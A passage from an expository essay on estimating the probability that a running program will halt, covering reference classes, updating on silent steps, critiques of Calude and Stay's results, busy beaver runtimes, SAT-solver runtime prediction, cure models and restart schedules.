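### Broad classes and narrow ones

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these classes the reference class problem. Narrower classes allow sharper forecasts, and when we know their halting rates exactly, using them can only reduce the average squared error. The 5-state machines are an extreme example. Blanchard and colleagues first run each machine for a limited number of steps and set aside those that halt or settle into a simple loop. Of the 6,011,979 machines that remain, 183 halt. Learning that a machine is in this remaining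 group therefore lowers our credence that it halts from 0.27 to 0.00003. The machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps is one of the 183.

We know the halting rate in this narrow class only because Blanchard and colleagues settled every machine in it. A forecaster usually has only a few settled cases. If m cases behave like independent draws from a class with halting rate p, the share of them that halt has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). For p = 0.4, this is about 0.22 with five cases and 0.005 with 10,000.

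Small classes also produce shares of exactly 0 or 1. If none of five similar programs halted, the observed share is 0, and no later evidence can move a credence of 0. One remedy is to blend the narrow class with a broad one:

credence = (h + s × b) / (m + s),

where h of the m narrow cases halted, b is the broad rate, and s is the number of cases the broad rate should count for. With h = 0, m = 5, b = 0.44 and s = 2, the credence is 0.13. As m grows, the narrow class takes over. The choice of s is a judgment about how much the program has in common with the rest of the broad class.

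### Programs that people write

Random programs are a poor guide to the programs on an ordinary computer. Machlin and Stout point out that computer scientists usually try to write programs that finish quickly, with operating systems as an important exception. For a finished program meant to produce an answer, a starting credence well above 0.9 that it halts seems reasonable, though this is a guess. The share of terminating programs in SV-COMP, a benchmark for software verifiers, has been measured, but those programs were chosen as test cases.

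People wrote the Goldbach program too, so this class would give it a credence above 0.9. According to Blanchard and colleagues, it needs only 25 states as a Turing machine. No one has a census of machines that size. Extending the trend from four states would suggest a number below 0.44, but that would be little more than a guess.

A closer match is the class of programs that search for a counterexample to a well-known conjecture in number theory. The searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis run forever. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The variant of the Goldbach program that allows any number with an odd count of prime factors, instead of only primes, also runs forever. A search based on Leonhard Euler's conjecture about sums of powers halts, because 27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5. Pólya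 conjectured that, up to any number above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd count of prime factors. A search based on his conjecture also halts, because the conjecture first fails at 906,150,257.

Two of these five programs halt, which gives a starting credence of 0.4. The list is short and far from random, and remembering one more case, whether it halted or not, would move the share by around 10 percentage points. These programs are still a much better reference class for the Goldbach program than human-written programs in general. Most of those halt because the people who wrote them knew how the work would end and designed them to stop there, whereas someone who writes a search for a counterexample doesn't know whether one exists.

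## Updating while the program keeps running

The credence of 0.4 that a conjecture search will halt applies before the search begins. Every step without a halt should lower it, since a program that eventually halts might already have done so and one that runs forever could not have. How far the credence falls depends on how long the halting programs in the reference class usually run.

Let h be the starting credence and S(t) the share of the halting programs in the class that run for more than t steps. After t steps, the programs that will halt later make up h × S(t) of the whole class, and the programs that never halt make up 1 − h. Everything else has stopped. So

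credence after t silent steps = h × S(t) / (h × S(t) + 1 − h).

In terms of odds, t silent steps multiply the odds of halting by S(t).

We can check the rule on the 20,736 two-state Turing machines. Of these, 9,784 halt and 10,952 never do, so the initial credence that a machine halts is 0.47. Only 2,872 of the halting machines run for more than one step. A machine still running after one step is therefore one of 2,872 + 10,952 = 13,824, and the credence that it halts drops to 0.21. If it is still running after six steps, the credence is 0, because BB(2), the most steps a halting two-state machine can take, is 6.

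h and S(t) must come from the same class of programs. If they do, running the program can correct some bad starting credences. For example, padding a language with programs that halt immediately pushes the base rate close to 1, but a single step without halting removes this effect, because any program still running must be one of the originals. Padding with programs that loop forever causes a lasting distortion, because running them never rules them out.

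### The tail matters more than the number of steps

Suppose h is 0.5 and S(t), the share of halting programs still running at time t, falls with either the square root of time or the logarithm of time.

| Silent steps | Credence if S(t) = t^(−1/2) | Credence if S(t) = 1/(1 + log10 t) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 1/4 |
| 10^4 | 0.01 | 1/6 |
| 10^13 | 3 in 10 million | 1/15 |

With the square-root tail, running a program four times as long without halting halves the odds that it will ever halt. With the logarithmic tail, halving the odds requires roughly squaring the number of steps. Ten thousand steps without halting lower the odds as much under the square-root tail as 10^99 steps do under the logarithmic one. An observer who knows exactly how long a program has run, but not which tail applies, can therefore infer very little about whether it will halt.

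The Goldbach program has run for about 2 × 10^18 rounds without halting. If we start with a credence of 0.4 that it halts and count each round as a step, that credence is now about 5 in 10 billion with the square-root tail and 0.03 with the logarithmic one.

Searches for counterexamples to Pólya's and Euler's conjectures halt at small enough numbers that both would have finished long ago. But we mostly remember cases where somebody found the counterexample, which biases the record toward short runs. In 1985, Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved a conjecture of Franz Mertens about sums in number theory without producing a number at which it fails. A search for such a number halts, but their proof doesn't show at which step. Fitting S(t) to recorded runtimes has to allow for such cases.

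### Calude and Stay's argument

It would be convenient to have a rule for lowering the credence that works for programs in general, with no need to measure runtimes. Calude and Stay (2008), in *Most programs stop quickly or never halt*, set out to derive one. They begin with a toy machine that has eight programs of three bits each:

| Program | 000 | 110 | 011 | 100 | 010 | 111 | 001 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
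| Halts at step | 1 | 1 | 8 | 14 | 15 | 16 | never | never |

If the program is still running after five steps, it must be one of the six programs left. Four of those will halt, so the chance of halting is 2/3. The formula gives the same answer with h = 6/8 and S(5) = 4/6. The chance is 2/3 from step 1 through step 7 because no program halts in steps 2 through 7. It then falls to 3/5 at step 8, 1/2 at step 14, 1/3 at step 15 and 0 at step 16.

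No algorithm can produce such a table for every program length on a universal machine, since it would have to know when the last halting program stops. Calude and Stay instead assume a probability distribution over times. They require it to be computable, in the sense that for any k one can calculate a time after which less than 2^(−k) of the probability remains. In their main example, the programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and time i has probability

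ρ(i) = 2^(−i) / (Υ × runtime of program number i),

or 0 if program number i never halts. The constant Υ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Chaitin's Ω is uncomputable, but Υ is computable, because a program that has already run for a long time adds almost nothing to Υ whether or not it halts later.

Their Theorem 2 then states that if a program has not stopped by a time T greater than k − ⌊log2 Υ⌋, the probability that it ever halts is less than 2^(−k). Each additional step without halting halves this bound, so lowering it from 1 to one in a million takes about 20 steps beyond a fixed constant. The theorem applies to programs of any length, including one that counts to 1,000 and stops.

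The toy machine shows a problem with reading this probability as a credence about the program. With the runtimes in the table and the paper's numbering of programs, Υ is about 0.0041, so the condition is T > k + 8. After 13 steps without halting, we can take k = 4, and the theorem gives a probability of halting below 1/16. But three of the five programs still running at that point eventually halt. The proof doesn't use universality, so the theorem applies to the toy machine even though it isn't universal.

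The proof adds up ρ(i) over all times from T onward, without using any information about the program being forecast. The sum is the probability that a time drawn at random from ρ is T or later. It applies to the program only if the runtimes of halting programs follow ρ, and nothing in the construction makes them do so. For instance, the probability of time 13 depends on how long program number 13 runs, which has no bearing on how many programs halt at step 13.

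Even a correct distribution of runtimes would give the forecaster only S(t), and they would still need h, the starting credence that the program will halt. If h is 0.99, the odds of halting are 99 times S(t).

### Stopping times are rare, but so are all times

Calude and Stay recognize that everything depends on the assumed distribution, and they defend it partly by arguing that any probability distribution must make most long times rare, so that in the limit the choice "doesn't matter very much". The limit is indeed 0 for every distribution, but a forecaster cares about how quickly the probability gets there, and the two tails above already differ by a factor of more than 200,000 after 10^13 steps.

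If an N-bit program halts at step t, a slightly longer program can run it, count the steps and print t. So t has a description of N + c bits, where c, the number of extra bits needed for counting, is small however large t is. Most numbers with m binary digits have no description much shorter than m bits. If t has m binary digits and m is well above N, t must therefore be one of the exceptions, which are called compressible.

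Calude and Stay proved that an N-bit program still running after 2^(2N + 2c + 1) steps can stop only at a compressible time, and that such times make up a vanishing share of all times. In their abstract, the threshold is 2^(N + constant). Calude and Desfontaines later proved a more general version in *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations* (2014). They showed that a threshold of around N × 2^N steps is enough and that it can't be lowered much.

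These results are correct, but they describe times, so they don't determine how likely a given program is to halt. A program that halts does so at exactly one step, and one step is a vanishing share of all steps whether or not the program ever reaches it.

Counting leads to the same conclusion without any theory of compression. The 2^N programs of N bits have at most 2^N different stopping times, so at most a fraction 2^(−k) of the first 2^(N + k) steps can be stopping times. This holds even if every program halts.

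Calude and Desfontaines write that if a program is still running after a time that depends on s, then either it halts at a time in a set of density below 1/s or it never halts. That statement is valid, but they then turn it into a probability of more than 1 − 1/s that the program never halts, "according to density", while noting that density is not a probability in the usual mathematical sense. Deriving a credence from the statement requires a value for S(t), which density doesn't provide.

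The thresholds are too large to reach anyway for the programs people care about. On one natural machine, the Goldbach program is 3,484 bits long, so the threshold in Calude and Stay's proof is about 10^2,099 steps. They call such computations hopeless for most interesting conjectures. They also warn that the threshold depends on the machine. One can build a universal machine on which the single bit 1 runs the search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. A program that short has a tiny threshold, but the search is no more or less likely to succeed.

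### The real wait grows like the busy beaver function

Bienvenu and colleagues worked out how long we would have to wait for most halting programs to stop on optimal machines, the family of languages for which they proved the error floor. Let L(k) be the longest finite runtime of any program of at most k bits. Like BB(n), L(k) grows faster than any computable function.

Suppose we run all programs of length at most n until no more than 2^(n − k) of the halting ones are still running. There are about 2^(n + 1) programs in total, so the halting programs still running make up at most about 2^(−k − 1) of them. Bienvenu and colleagues show that reaching this point takes between L(k − a) and L(k + b) steps, where a is at most of order log k and b is at most of order log n. They have a sharper result for the middle of the range, where the number of halting programs still running after L(n/2) steps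 is 2^(n/2), up to a constant factor.

The lower limit holds because h(n), the number of programs of length at most n that halt, takes about n bits to describe. If t steps are enough, we can find h(n) by running every program for t steps, counting those that stop, and adding the number of halting programs still running. That last number fits into about n − k bits, so t must provide roughly the remaining k bits. The same is true of every time later than t, so t must be greater than every number with a description noticeably shorter than k bits. One of those numbers is the longest runtime of the programs of that length.

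For the upper limit, keeping only the first k binary digits of h(n) and replacing the rest with zeros gives a number slightly below h(n). Once that many programs have halted, at most about 2^(n − k) more will halt. The time needed to reach that count can be calculated from n and the k digits.

According to Theorem 2, a program's chance of halting drops below 2^(−k) after about k steps. But on an optimal machine, reaching a fraction that small actually takes about L(k) steps.

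This rules out any forecasting rule that lowers its credence according to a computable schedule q(t) that tends to 0. For each k, we can calculate a step by which q(t) has fallen below 2^(−k − 1). For large k, this step comes before L(k − a), because L outgrows every computable function. More than 2^(n − k) halting programs are therefore still running at that step, so the share of running programs that will halt is greater than q(t).

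A forecaster who follows the schedule becomes overconfident without limit. If q(t) is a computable schedule that tends to 0, its square root is also computable and tends to 0, so the true share eventually exceeds the square root too. At a late enough time, when the forecaster's credence is 10^(−100), more than one program in 10^50 will still halt.

Letting the schedule depend on the program's length n doesn't help, because we can repeat the argument with k set to n/2. Stopping the credence from falling below some positive floor doesn't work either, because after L(n) steps, no program of length n that is still running will ever halt. The floor is then too high, although nobody can calculate L(n).

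Halting times have the same kind of tail when each bit of a program is chosen by a coin toss. As programs halt, the running total of their probabilities approaches Ω, the probability that a program chosen this way halts. According to *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, the time this total takes to get its first N bits right grows faster than any computable function of N. We can't be sure that the programs that will halt later have a combined probability below 2^(−N) until those bits are right.

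These results apply only eventually, to long programs and long waits. The constants in a and b can be so large that the theorem implies nothing about the first 10^18 steps. On a machine with 20 rounds of padding, S(t) falls below about one in a million after a single step. For some narrower classes of programs, we can calculate S(t) exactly, such as a class in which every halting program counts down from a number written in its text. The theorem therefore allows a good schedule for a particular class, but not one that works for every program on an optimal machine.

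### A cutoff from sampled runtimes

In 2018, Calude and Monica Dumitrescu published an algorithm that ran a program up to a cutoff taken from an assumed distribution of runtimes. They later conceded that this choice "can be rather subjective and hard to substantiate". *A statistical anytime algorithm for the Halting Problem* (2020) replaces the assumed distribution with a sample of runtimes.

The user picks an acceptable error rate ε, a precision λ smaller than ε, and a risk δ that the sample is misleading. The algorithm then draws

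N = ln(1/δ) / (2λ²)

halting programs, rounded up, and runs each of them until it stops. It sorts the N runtimes and takes as its cutoff T the one that a share 1 − ε + λ of them do not exceed. After this preparation, it can judge any program by running it for T steps. If the program hasn't stopped by then, the algorithm declares that it never will.

With ε = 0.005, λ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the sample contains about 2.3 million programs, and the cutoff is the runtime that 99.6 percent of them do not exceed. A smaller sample is enough if the user accepts a larger error. With 100,000 programs, ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.005, the risk δ is about 0.007.

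A summary near the end of the paper describes a simpler version that uses the longest runtime in the sample as the cutoff. This version needs far fewer programs. If more than 0.5 percent of halting programs ran past the cutoff, all N halting programs in the sample would have had to miss that group, and the probability of this is below 0.995^N. With 919 programs, that probability is under 1 percent. The drawback is a later cutoff, and a single slow program in the sample can make it much later.

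Both versions guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that at most a fraction ε of halting programs run longer than T, or S(T) ≤ ε in the notation used here. This limits how often the algorithm declares a halting program non-halting. Someone watching a program that is still running wants to know what fraction of the programs declared non-halting do halt. The guarantee doesn't limit that fraction, which also depends on h, and the algorithm can't estimate h because it samples only programs that halt.

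Suppose S(T) is exactly 0.005. If h is 0.5, the formula gives a credence of about 0.005 that a program still running at the cutoff will halt. If h is 0.99, which is plausible for finished software, the credence is 0.33, so a third of the programs that the algorithm classifies as endless will halt. If h is 0.999, most of the programs it classifies as endless will halt.

The guarantee covers programs drawn in the same way as the sampled ones. No algorithm can draw halting programs with the probabilities that coin tosses would give them. If one could, it would produce a particular halting program p with probability 2^(−|p|)/Ω. We could calculate that probability to any precision by working through the algorithm's possible random choices, and then compute Ω from it, which is impossible. Calude and Dumitrescu instead draw from a computable list of halting programs, which gives a distribution whose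 tail is also computable. Their cutoff therefore doesn't contradict the busy beaver result, but it may not suit programs that come from somewhere else.

For users with little time, they suggest a variant that runs many programs side by side for a limited time and uses those that halt as the sample. This is riskier because the sample, however large, leaves out programs that would halt later, so the guarantee no longer covers all halting programs.

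### A machine that is silent for longer than anyone could watch

Known six-state Turing machines show how heavy the tail of a runtime distribution can be. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page maintained by an online community of busy beaver researchers, reports that the longest-running one known to halt takes more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps.

The double arrow stands for a tower of powers. 10↑↑2 is 10^10, and 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10), or a 1 followed by 10 billion zeros. 10↑↑4 has far more digits than there are atoms in the universe (Quanta Magazine, *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math*). The rightmost part of the record, 10↑↑8, is a tower of eight tens. Its value is the number of tens in a second tower, whose value is the number of tens in a third. The value of the third tower is a lower bound on the runtime.

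A contributor known as mxdys discovered the machine in June 2025. Nobody can run it to the end, so mxdys worked out rules that each cover an enormous number of steps. BusyBeaverWiki's *1RB1RA_1RC1RZ_1LD0RF_1RA0LE_0LD1RC_1RA0RE*, whose title is the machine's instruction table, lists these rules and links to a computer-checked proof.

In outline, the machine stores a number b and runs a countdown, each tick of which replaces b with 2^b − 1. The first countdown has seven ticks and starts with b = 63. When a countdown ends, the machine starts a new one if the number of ticks leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and halts if the remainder is 2. Each new countdown has a length comparable to the huge numbers the machine has just built. The three countdowns leave remainders of 1, 1 and 2, so the machine halts after the third.

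No simple formula for S(t) fits the six-state machines, because some of them halt extremely late. There are 28^12, or about 2.3 × 10^17, six-state machines. With the square-root tail, we would expect less than one of them to halt after step 10^35. With the logarithmic tail, the expected number falls below one at around 10^(2 × 10^17) steps, which is still far less than 10↑↑4. BusyBeaverWiki lists at least a dozen six-state machines that halt after more than 10↑↑4 steps.

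The fact that a machine hasn't halted is still good evidence early on that it never will, because many machines halt within a few steps. Hardly any halt later, so further running adds little evidence. At the end of October 2026, 1,303 six-state machines were holdouts, meaning that no decider or hand proof had settled them, and all of them had run for at least 10^13 steps. The square-root tail with h = 0.5 would give each a credence of 3 in 10 million of halting. Yet heuristic arguments suggest that some of these machines, listed on BusyBeaverWiki, will halt.

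The formula goes wrong here partly because it counts every machine that never halts, including the vast majority that deciders have already proved non-halting. Among the holdouts, the relevant comparison is between machines that will halt and non-halting machines that have resisted proof, so failed proof attempts are also evidence. Running the holdouts longer changes that comparison only if some of them halt. Researchers have already run all but about 190 of them for 10^15 steps. The record machine would also still have been running at that point, since the first tick of its first countdown alone takes more than 10^19 steps.

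## Predicting runtimes from data and setting a cutoff

No simple curve fits the runtimes of six-state Turing machines. Everyday software has more regular runtimes, and people can often use records of past runs to predict how long a program will take on a new input.

Much of the research on predicting runtimes concerns solvers for the Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. Trying every combination of values would eventually settle any formula, so many solvers are certain to halt, and only their runtime is uncertain.

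### From recorded runs to a forecast

Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, compared prediction methods on 11 algorithms for SAT and two other families of hard problems. They ran each algorithm on many inputs, recorded the times, and stopped any run that reached one hour. They described each input by its features, which are numbers a computer can calculate quickly. A SAT formula had 138 features, including its size and measurements from short trial runs. They fitted models to predict the logarithm of the runtime from the features, and tested them on inputs not used for fitting.

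Runtimes vary so much that a few very long runs would dominate the fit without the logarithm. Taking the logarithm makes an error of a factor of three count the same for a one-second run as for a 20-minute run.

The best method overall was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts inputs into groups by testing their features, and uses a group's average log runtime as the prediction for any new input that falls in it. Each group is in effect a narrow reference class, and the fitting procedure sets its boundaries.

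The runtimes of the solver Minisat on a mix of formulas from SAT competitions varied by almost six orders of magnitude. The forest's root mean squared error was 0.47 in the base-10 logarithm, so a typical prediction was off by a factor of about three. For the commercial solver Gurobi on a very mixed set of optimization problems, the error was 1.17, or a factor of 15. Even rough predictions can be useful. SATzilla, a program that chooses among several solvers by predicting their performance, won five medals in each of the 2007 and 2009 SAT competitions with a simpler model whose predictions were usually within a factor of about ten.

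### Runs that reach the time limit

A run stopped after an hour is called censored, because we know only that it needs more than an hour. In their main comparison, Hutter and colleagues followed the usual practice of counting such runs as if they had finished at the limit. As a result, a model that predicts one hour for a formula that would take a year gets a perfect score on that formula.

In tests, leaving out censored runs (those stopped at the time limit) made the predictions too low, because the slow cases were missing. Counting them as finished at the limit gave good predictions below the limit but not above it. A better method first fits a model to the finished runs. For each censored run, it then draws a runtime from the part of the model's predicted distribution above the time limit. It refits the model with these values included and repeats the process until the results settle.

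When every run had the same limit, this method gave unbiased predictions up to about twice that limit, a narrow range when runtimes vary by factors of thousands. The model's predictions for the runs it had filled in were also often overconfident. Using different limits for different inputs worked much better.

*Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (2026) describes an estimator that also extrapolates cautiously. It reads the log of an unfinished solver run and projects the run's total time. It accepts a projection right away only if that total is no more than twice the time the log already covers. If every attempt to fit a curve fails, it assigns the run a large fixed time. This removes the run from the comparison of solver settings, but it is not evidence that the run would finish at that time.

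### Predicting the whole runtime distribution

Many solvers make random choices, so their runtime varies even on a single input. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions*, ran five such solvers 100 times on each input, using different random seeds. On most of their seven datasets, a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the runtime follows a bell curve, fit the runtimes best.

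They then trained a small neural network to predict the distribution's parameters from an input's features, by maximizing the probability it gave to the observed runtimes. On four of the seven datasets, its predictions for new inputs were nearly as good as distributions fitted to 100 runs on each of those inputs. On one large dataset, 16 training runs per input were enough, which would have saved almost 2,000 hours of processor time.

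Eggensperger and colleagues kept only inputs that the algorithm always solved within the time limit. Their network therefore estimates S(t), the share of halting runs that last longer than t, but not h, the share of all runs that halt.

### What language models add

Language models can read a program directly, which removes the need to design features by hand. Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Regression Language Models for Code*, trained a model with 300 million parameters to read code and output a number. Its best-known result is for memory use, where its predictions had a rank correlation above 0.9 on solutions to programming problems. The tests of running time used neural networks and GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The trained model beat GPT-5 in every domain where the two were compared, even when GPT-5 had about 50 solved examples in its prompt.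 *LLMPerf* (2025) also predicts kernel times from source code, and it too uses the logarithm of the time.

In *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave three language models descriptions of AI training and inference jobs, rather than the code, and asked them to predict how long the jobs would take. On 16 held-out text-generation jobs, a random forest fitted to 32 similar jobs had an average error of 5 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 19 percent without examples and 8 percent with five. Two smaller open models, without examples, underestimated the times by 90 and 99 percent. On one type of training job, however, Claude's predictions without examples had a lower percentage error than those of any fitted model. General knowledge can replace some of the data, but a simple model fitted to a few dozen relevant runs is hard to beat. Ofengenden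 and Andriushchenko (2026) found in *AgentTime* that AI agents are not especially good at predicting their own runtimes and mostly overestimate them.

Nearly all of these datasets consist of runs that finished. Akhauri and colleagues, for example, could time only 12,652 of about 18,200 kernels, because the rest did not run successfully. More such records would not teach a model to recognize programs that never halt. *CWM* (2025) acknowledges this limitation for a language model trained on step-by-step records of running code.

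### When the average misleads

Some solvers finish quickly on most runs but take extremely long on a few. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) defines a runtime distribution as heavy-tailed if S(t) falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In 2000, Carla Gomes, Bart Selman, Nuno Crato and Henry Kautz reported that the runtimes of randomized solvers for SAT and related problems can have power-law tails, in which S(t) falls roughly like t^(−α) with α > 0. If α is 1 or less, the mean runtime is infinite.

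With the square-root tail S(t) = t^(−1/2), for example, half of the runs finish by step 4, but the mean runtime is infinite. An experimenter who stops every run at step c will still record a finite average, about 2√c − 1. This average is about 2,000 with a limit of a million steps and about 2 million with a limit of a trillion, although the median is 4 in both cases. The average therefore mostly reflects the experimenter's choice of limit.

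The lognormal distribution's mean is finite but can be far above its median, which matters when predictions of log runtime are used to plan a budget. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.47, as for Minisat, the mean runtime is 1.8 times the predicted one. With Gurobi's 1.17, it is nearly 40 times the prediction.

### When some runs never finish

Some SAT solvers use local search, which keeps changing the values of variables until the formula becomes true. If no values make it true, the search runs forever unless it has a time limit. Hutter and colleagues tested local search only on formulas known to have a solution. A user who doesn't know which formulas have one must estimate both how many runs will finish and how long those will take.

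Medical statisticians have the same problem with relapses. Some patients are cured and will never relapse, while others will relapse later, and the two groups look alike when a study ends. The mixture cure model describes both groups at once. Applied to programs, it is

share still running after t steps = (1 − h) + h × S(t).

Statisticians call 1 − h the cure fraction. Dividing the second term by the sum gives the earlier formula for the credence after t steps without halting.

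We fit the model by choosing the h and S that make the data most probable. A run that halts at step t contributes a factor of h × (S(t − 1) − S(t)), and a run censored at step c contributes (1 − h) + h × S(c). Both h and S can depend on features. *A 2-step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models* (2022) uses one model for the probability of being cured and another for the timing of events among everyone else. For local search, some features might help predict whether a formula has a solution, and others how long the solver needs to find it.

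### Two models that fit equally well

Suppose we run 1,000 programs for 10,000 steps, and 495 of them halt. In model A, half of all programs never halt, and the rest follow the square-root tail. In model B, every program halts. The number still running matches model A's for the first 10,000 steps, then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time.

| Steps | Halted in model A | Halted in model B |
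|---|---|---|
| 100 | 450 | 450 |
| 10,000 | 495 | 495 |
| 100 million | 500 | 995 |
| No limit | 500 | 1,000 |

Both models assign the same probability to anything we could observe in the first 10,000 steps. For a program still running at that point, model A assigns a probability of 0.01 that it will halt, and model B assigns 1. Repeating the experiment with a million programs would not help us choose between the models, because both assign the same probabilities to those results too.

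In statistical terms, h is not identifiable from these data. *A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations* (2023) gives the general reason: if observation ends before the last possible event, later events and events that never happen are "indistinguishable". To tell them apart, a study has to follow its subjects past the last possible event, a condition statisticians call sufficient follow-up.

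For n-state Turing machines started on a blank tape, that point is BB(n). No algorithm can compute BB(n), or even an upper bound on it, for every n, so a general method for estimating the halting share from censored runs cannot include a general rule for how long to run them.

Assuming a particular shape for S(t) can make h identifiable. For example, assuming that the runtimes of halting programs are lognormal rules out Model B, whose curve bends sharply at exactly 10,000 steps. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) distinguishes this kind of identifiability, which depends only on the model's mathematical form, from the kind that depends on follow-up. The assumed shape then determines the curve beyond the end of the data, where nobody can check it.

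The assumed tail also determines how much follow-up seems enough. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) estimates this with a fitted curve for the patients who are not cured. For 99 percent of the halting programs to have stopped, the square-root tail requires 10,000 steps, and the logarithmic tail, S(t) = 1/(1 + log10 t), requires 10^99.

Researchers often take a long flat stretch at the end of the survival curve as a sign that follow-up was sufficient. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging this by eye can lead them to overestimate the cure fraction. Anyone who judged six-state Turing machines this way would miss the few that halt extremely late.

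Unlike with patients, we can sometimes prove that a program will never halt. Suppose a decider proves this for 400 of the 505 programs still running. At least 495 of the 1,000 programs halt and at least 400 don't, so h must be between 0.495 and 0.6, whatever the shape of the tail. The proofs narrow these bounds for the whole class only by shrinking the undecided group, so the credence for the other 105 programs could still be anything from 0 to 1.

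### Restarting a randomized algorithm

Sometimes we can choose a good cutoff without knowing whether the current run would ever finish. If an algorithm makes random choices, starting again on the same input gives it a new chance to be lucky. Let T be the number of steps a run would need, and suppose we restart whenever a run reaches c steps. An attempt costs min(T, c) steps and succeeds with probability P(T ≤ c), so we need 1/P(T ≤ c) attempts on average. The expected total cost is

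E[min(T, c)] / P(T ≤ c).

Suppose half of the runs finish at step 10 and the other half never finish. With a cutoff of 10, half of the attempts succeed, so restarting until one finishes takes 20 steps on average. With a cutoff of 9, no attempt succeeds. With a cutoff of 1,000, the average is (5 + 500)/0.5 = 1,010 steps, because every run that never finishes wastes another 990 steps. Without a cutoff, the expected number of steps is infinite.

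Restarts can also help when every run would finish eventually. With the square-root tail, the best cutoff is about 3 steps, and the expected total runtime is about 6 steps instead of infinite. The chance of needing more than k attempts shrinks exponentially with k, so the heavy tail disappears. According to *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT*, most state-of-the-art SAT solvers use restarts. Restarts don't help if runtimes are exponentially distributed, because a run that has lasted a long time is just as likely to finish in the next step as a new one.

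The formula depends only on what happens in the first c steps. If models A and B described repeated runs of one randomized algorithm, the formula would give the same value for both at every cutoff up to 10,000 steps, even though their predictions about whether an unfinished run would ever finish are completely different. We would need to know more about runtimes beyond 10,000 steps only to find out whether a later cutoff is better.

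If the runtime distribution is unknown, we can use a schedule that Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman published in 1993. Its cutoffs are

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each extension of the list repeats everything so far and then adds the next power of two. The schedule divides its time evenly among the cutoffs. In the first seven runs, for instance, cutoffs of 1, 2 and 4 each get four steps in total. Some cutoff in the list is close to the best one, and the time spent on the others adds only a logarithmic factor. If the best strategy for a known distribution takes an expected M steps, the schedule takes on the order of M log M. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which applies restarts to robot motion planning, notes that no strategy can beat this bound in the worst case.

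In the example where half of the runs finish at step 10, the first useful cutoff is 16, and the schedule reaches it after 64 steps. The schedule takes roughly 140 steps on average, compared with 20 for someone who knows the distribution. A simpler alternative is to draw each cutoff t at random with probability 6/(π²t²), which also takes on the order of M log M steps.

All of this assumes that some runs on this input can finish. If a formula has no solution, local search fails however often we restart it, so we need another rule for when to give up.

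### When to stop waiting for a deterministic program

A deterministic program does exactly the same thing each time it runs, so there is no point in restarting it. We can only keep waiting or stop. If the chance of halting per step keeps falling, waiting is worthwhile only while

(chance of halting in the next step) × (value of the answer) > (cost of the step).

For a program that has been silent for t steps, the chance of halting in the next step is

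h × (S(t) − S(t + 1)) / (1 − h + h × S(t)).

Suppose h is 0.5 and the answer is worth as much to us as a million steps of computing. With the square-root tail, we should stop after about 6,200 steps, when the credence that the program will ever halt is 0.012. With the logarithmic tail, we should stop after about 14,000 steps, even though the credence is still 0.16, because the remaining probability is spread over so many steps that continuing isn't worthwhile. The credences at the stopping points differ by a factor of 13, but the cutoffs differ by a factor of only about two.

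The rule for a single step can fail if the chance of halting rises later. Suppose we assign a deterministic program a 0.5 probability of halting at step 10 and a 0.5 probability of never halting. The chance that it halts in the first step is 0, so we would stop immediately under the rule. But if we value the answer at 100 steps of computation, running the program for 10 steps gains 50 on average and uses only 10. In such cases, we have to consider many steps together, and continuing is worthwhile if the expected gain by some later cutoff exceeds the expected number of steps used. Hutter and colleagues credit E. Fink, who worked on AI planning in the 1990s, with using runtime predictions to choose time limits that maximize a given measure of value.

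Doubling the number of rounds already checked for the Goldbach program would add 2 × 10^18 rounds. If we start from a credence of 0.4 that the program halts, the chance that it halts during those additional rounds is about 1 in 2,000 with the logarithmic tail and about 1 in 7 billion with the square-root tail. If we care only about finding a counterexample, it would have to be worth 2,000 times the cost of the search in the first case and 7 billion times in the second.

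## Using the intermediate results of an unfinished numerical calculation

While the Goldbach program runs, the simplest evidence it provides is that it hasn't stopped yet. Many numerical programs provide more evidence than that. A loop that solves an equation usually estimates its remaining error in each round and stops once the estimate falls below a chosen tolerance. If the estimates so far are 1, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064 and the tolerance is 0.0001, we can make a good guess about when the loop will stop.

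Probabilistic numerics studies how to draw probabilistic conclusions from unfinished calculations. In *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) call for algorithms that treat the exact answer as unknown and every evaluation so far as data, and that output a probability distribution over the answer. They note that ordinary numerical software already estimates its errors, but mostly to decide when to stop.

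*Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (Cockayne, Oates and colleagues, 2017) formally defines a probabilistic numerical method as an information operator, which lists what the calculation has found (such as the values of a function at ten points), and a rule that turns a starting distribution and this list into a distribution over the answer. The method is Bayesian if the rule is to condition the starting distribution on the list. The unknown answer is fixed, not random, as it is in a halting question.

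### An integral from two evaluations, then four

Suppose we want the area under sin(x²) between x = 0 and x = 1. No elementary formula gives the integral, so we evaluate the function at a few points.

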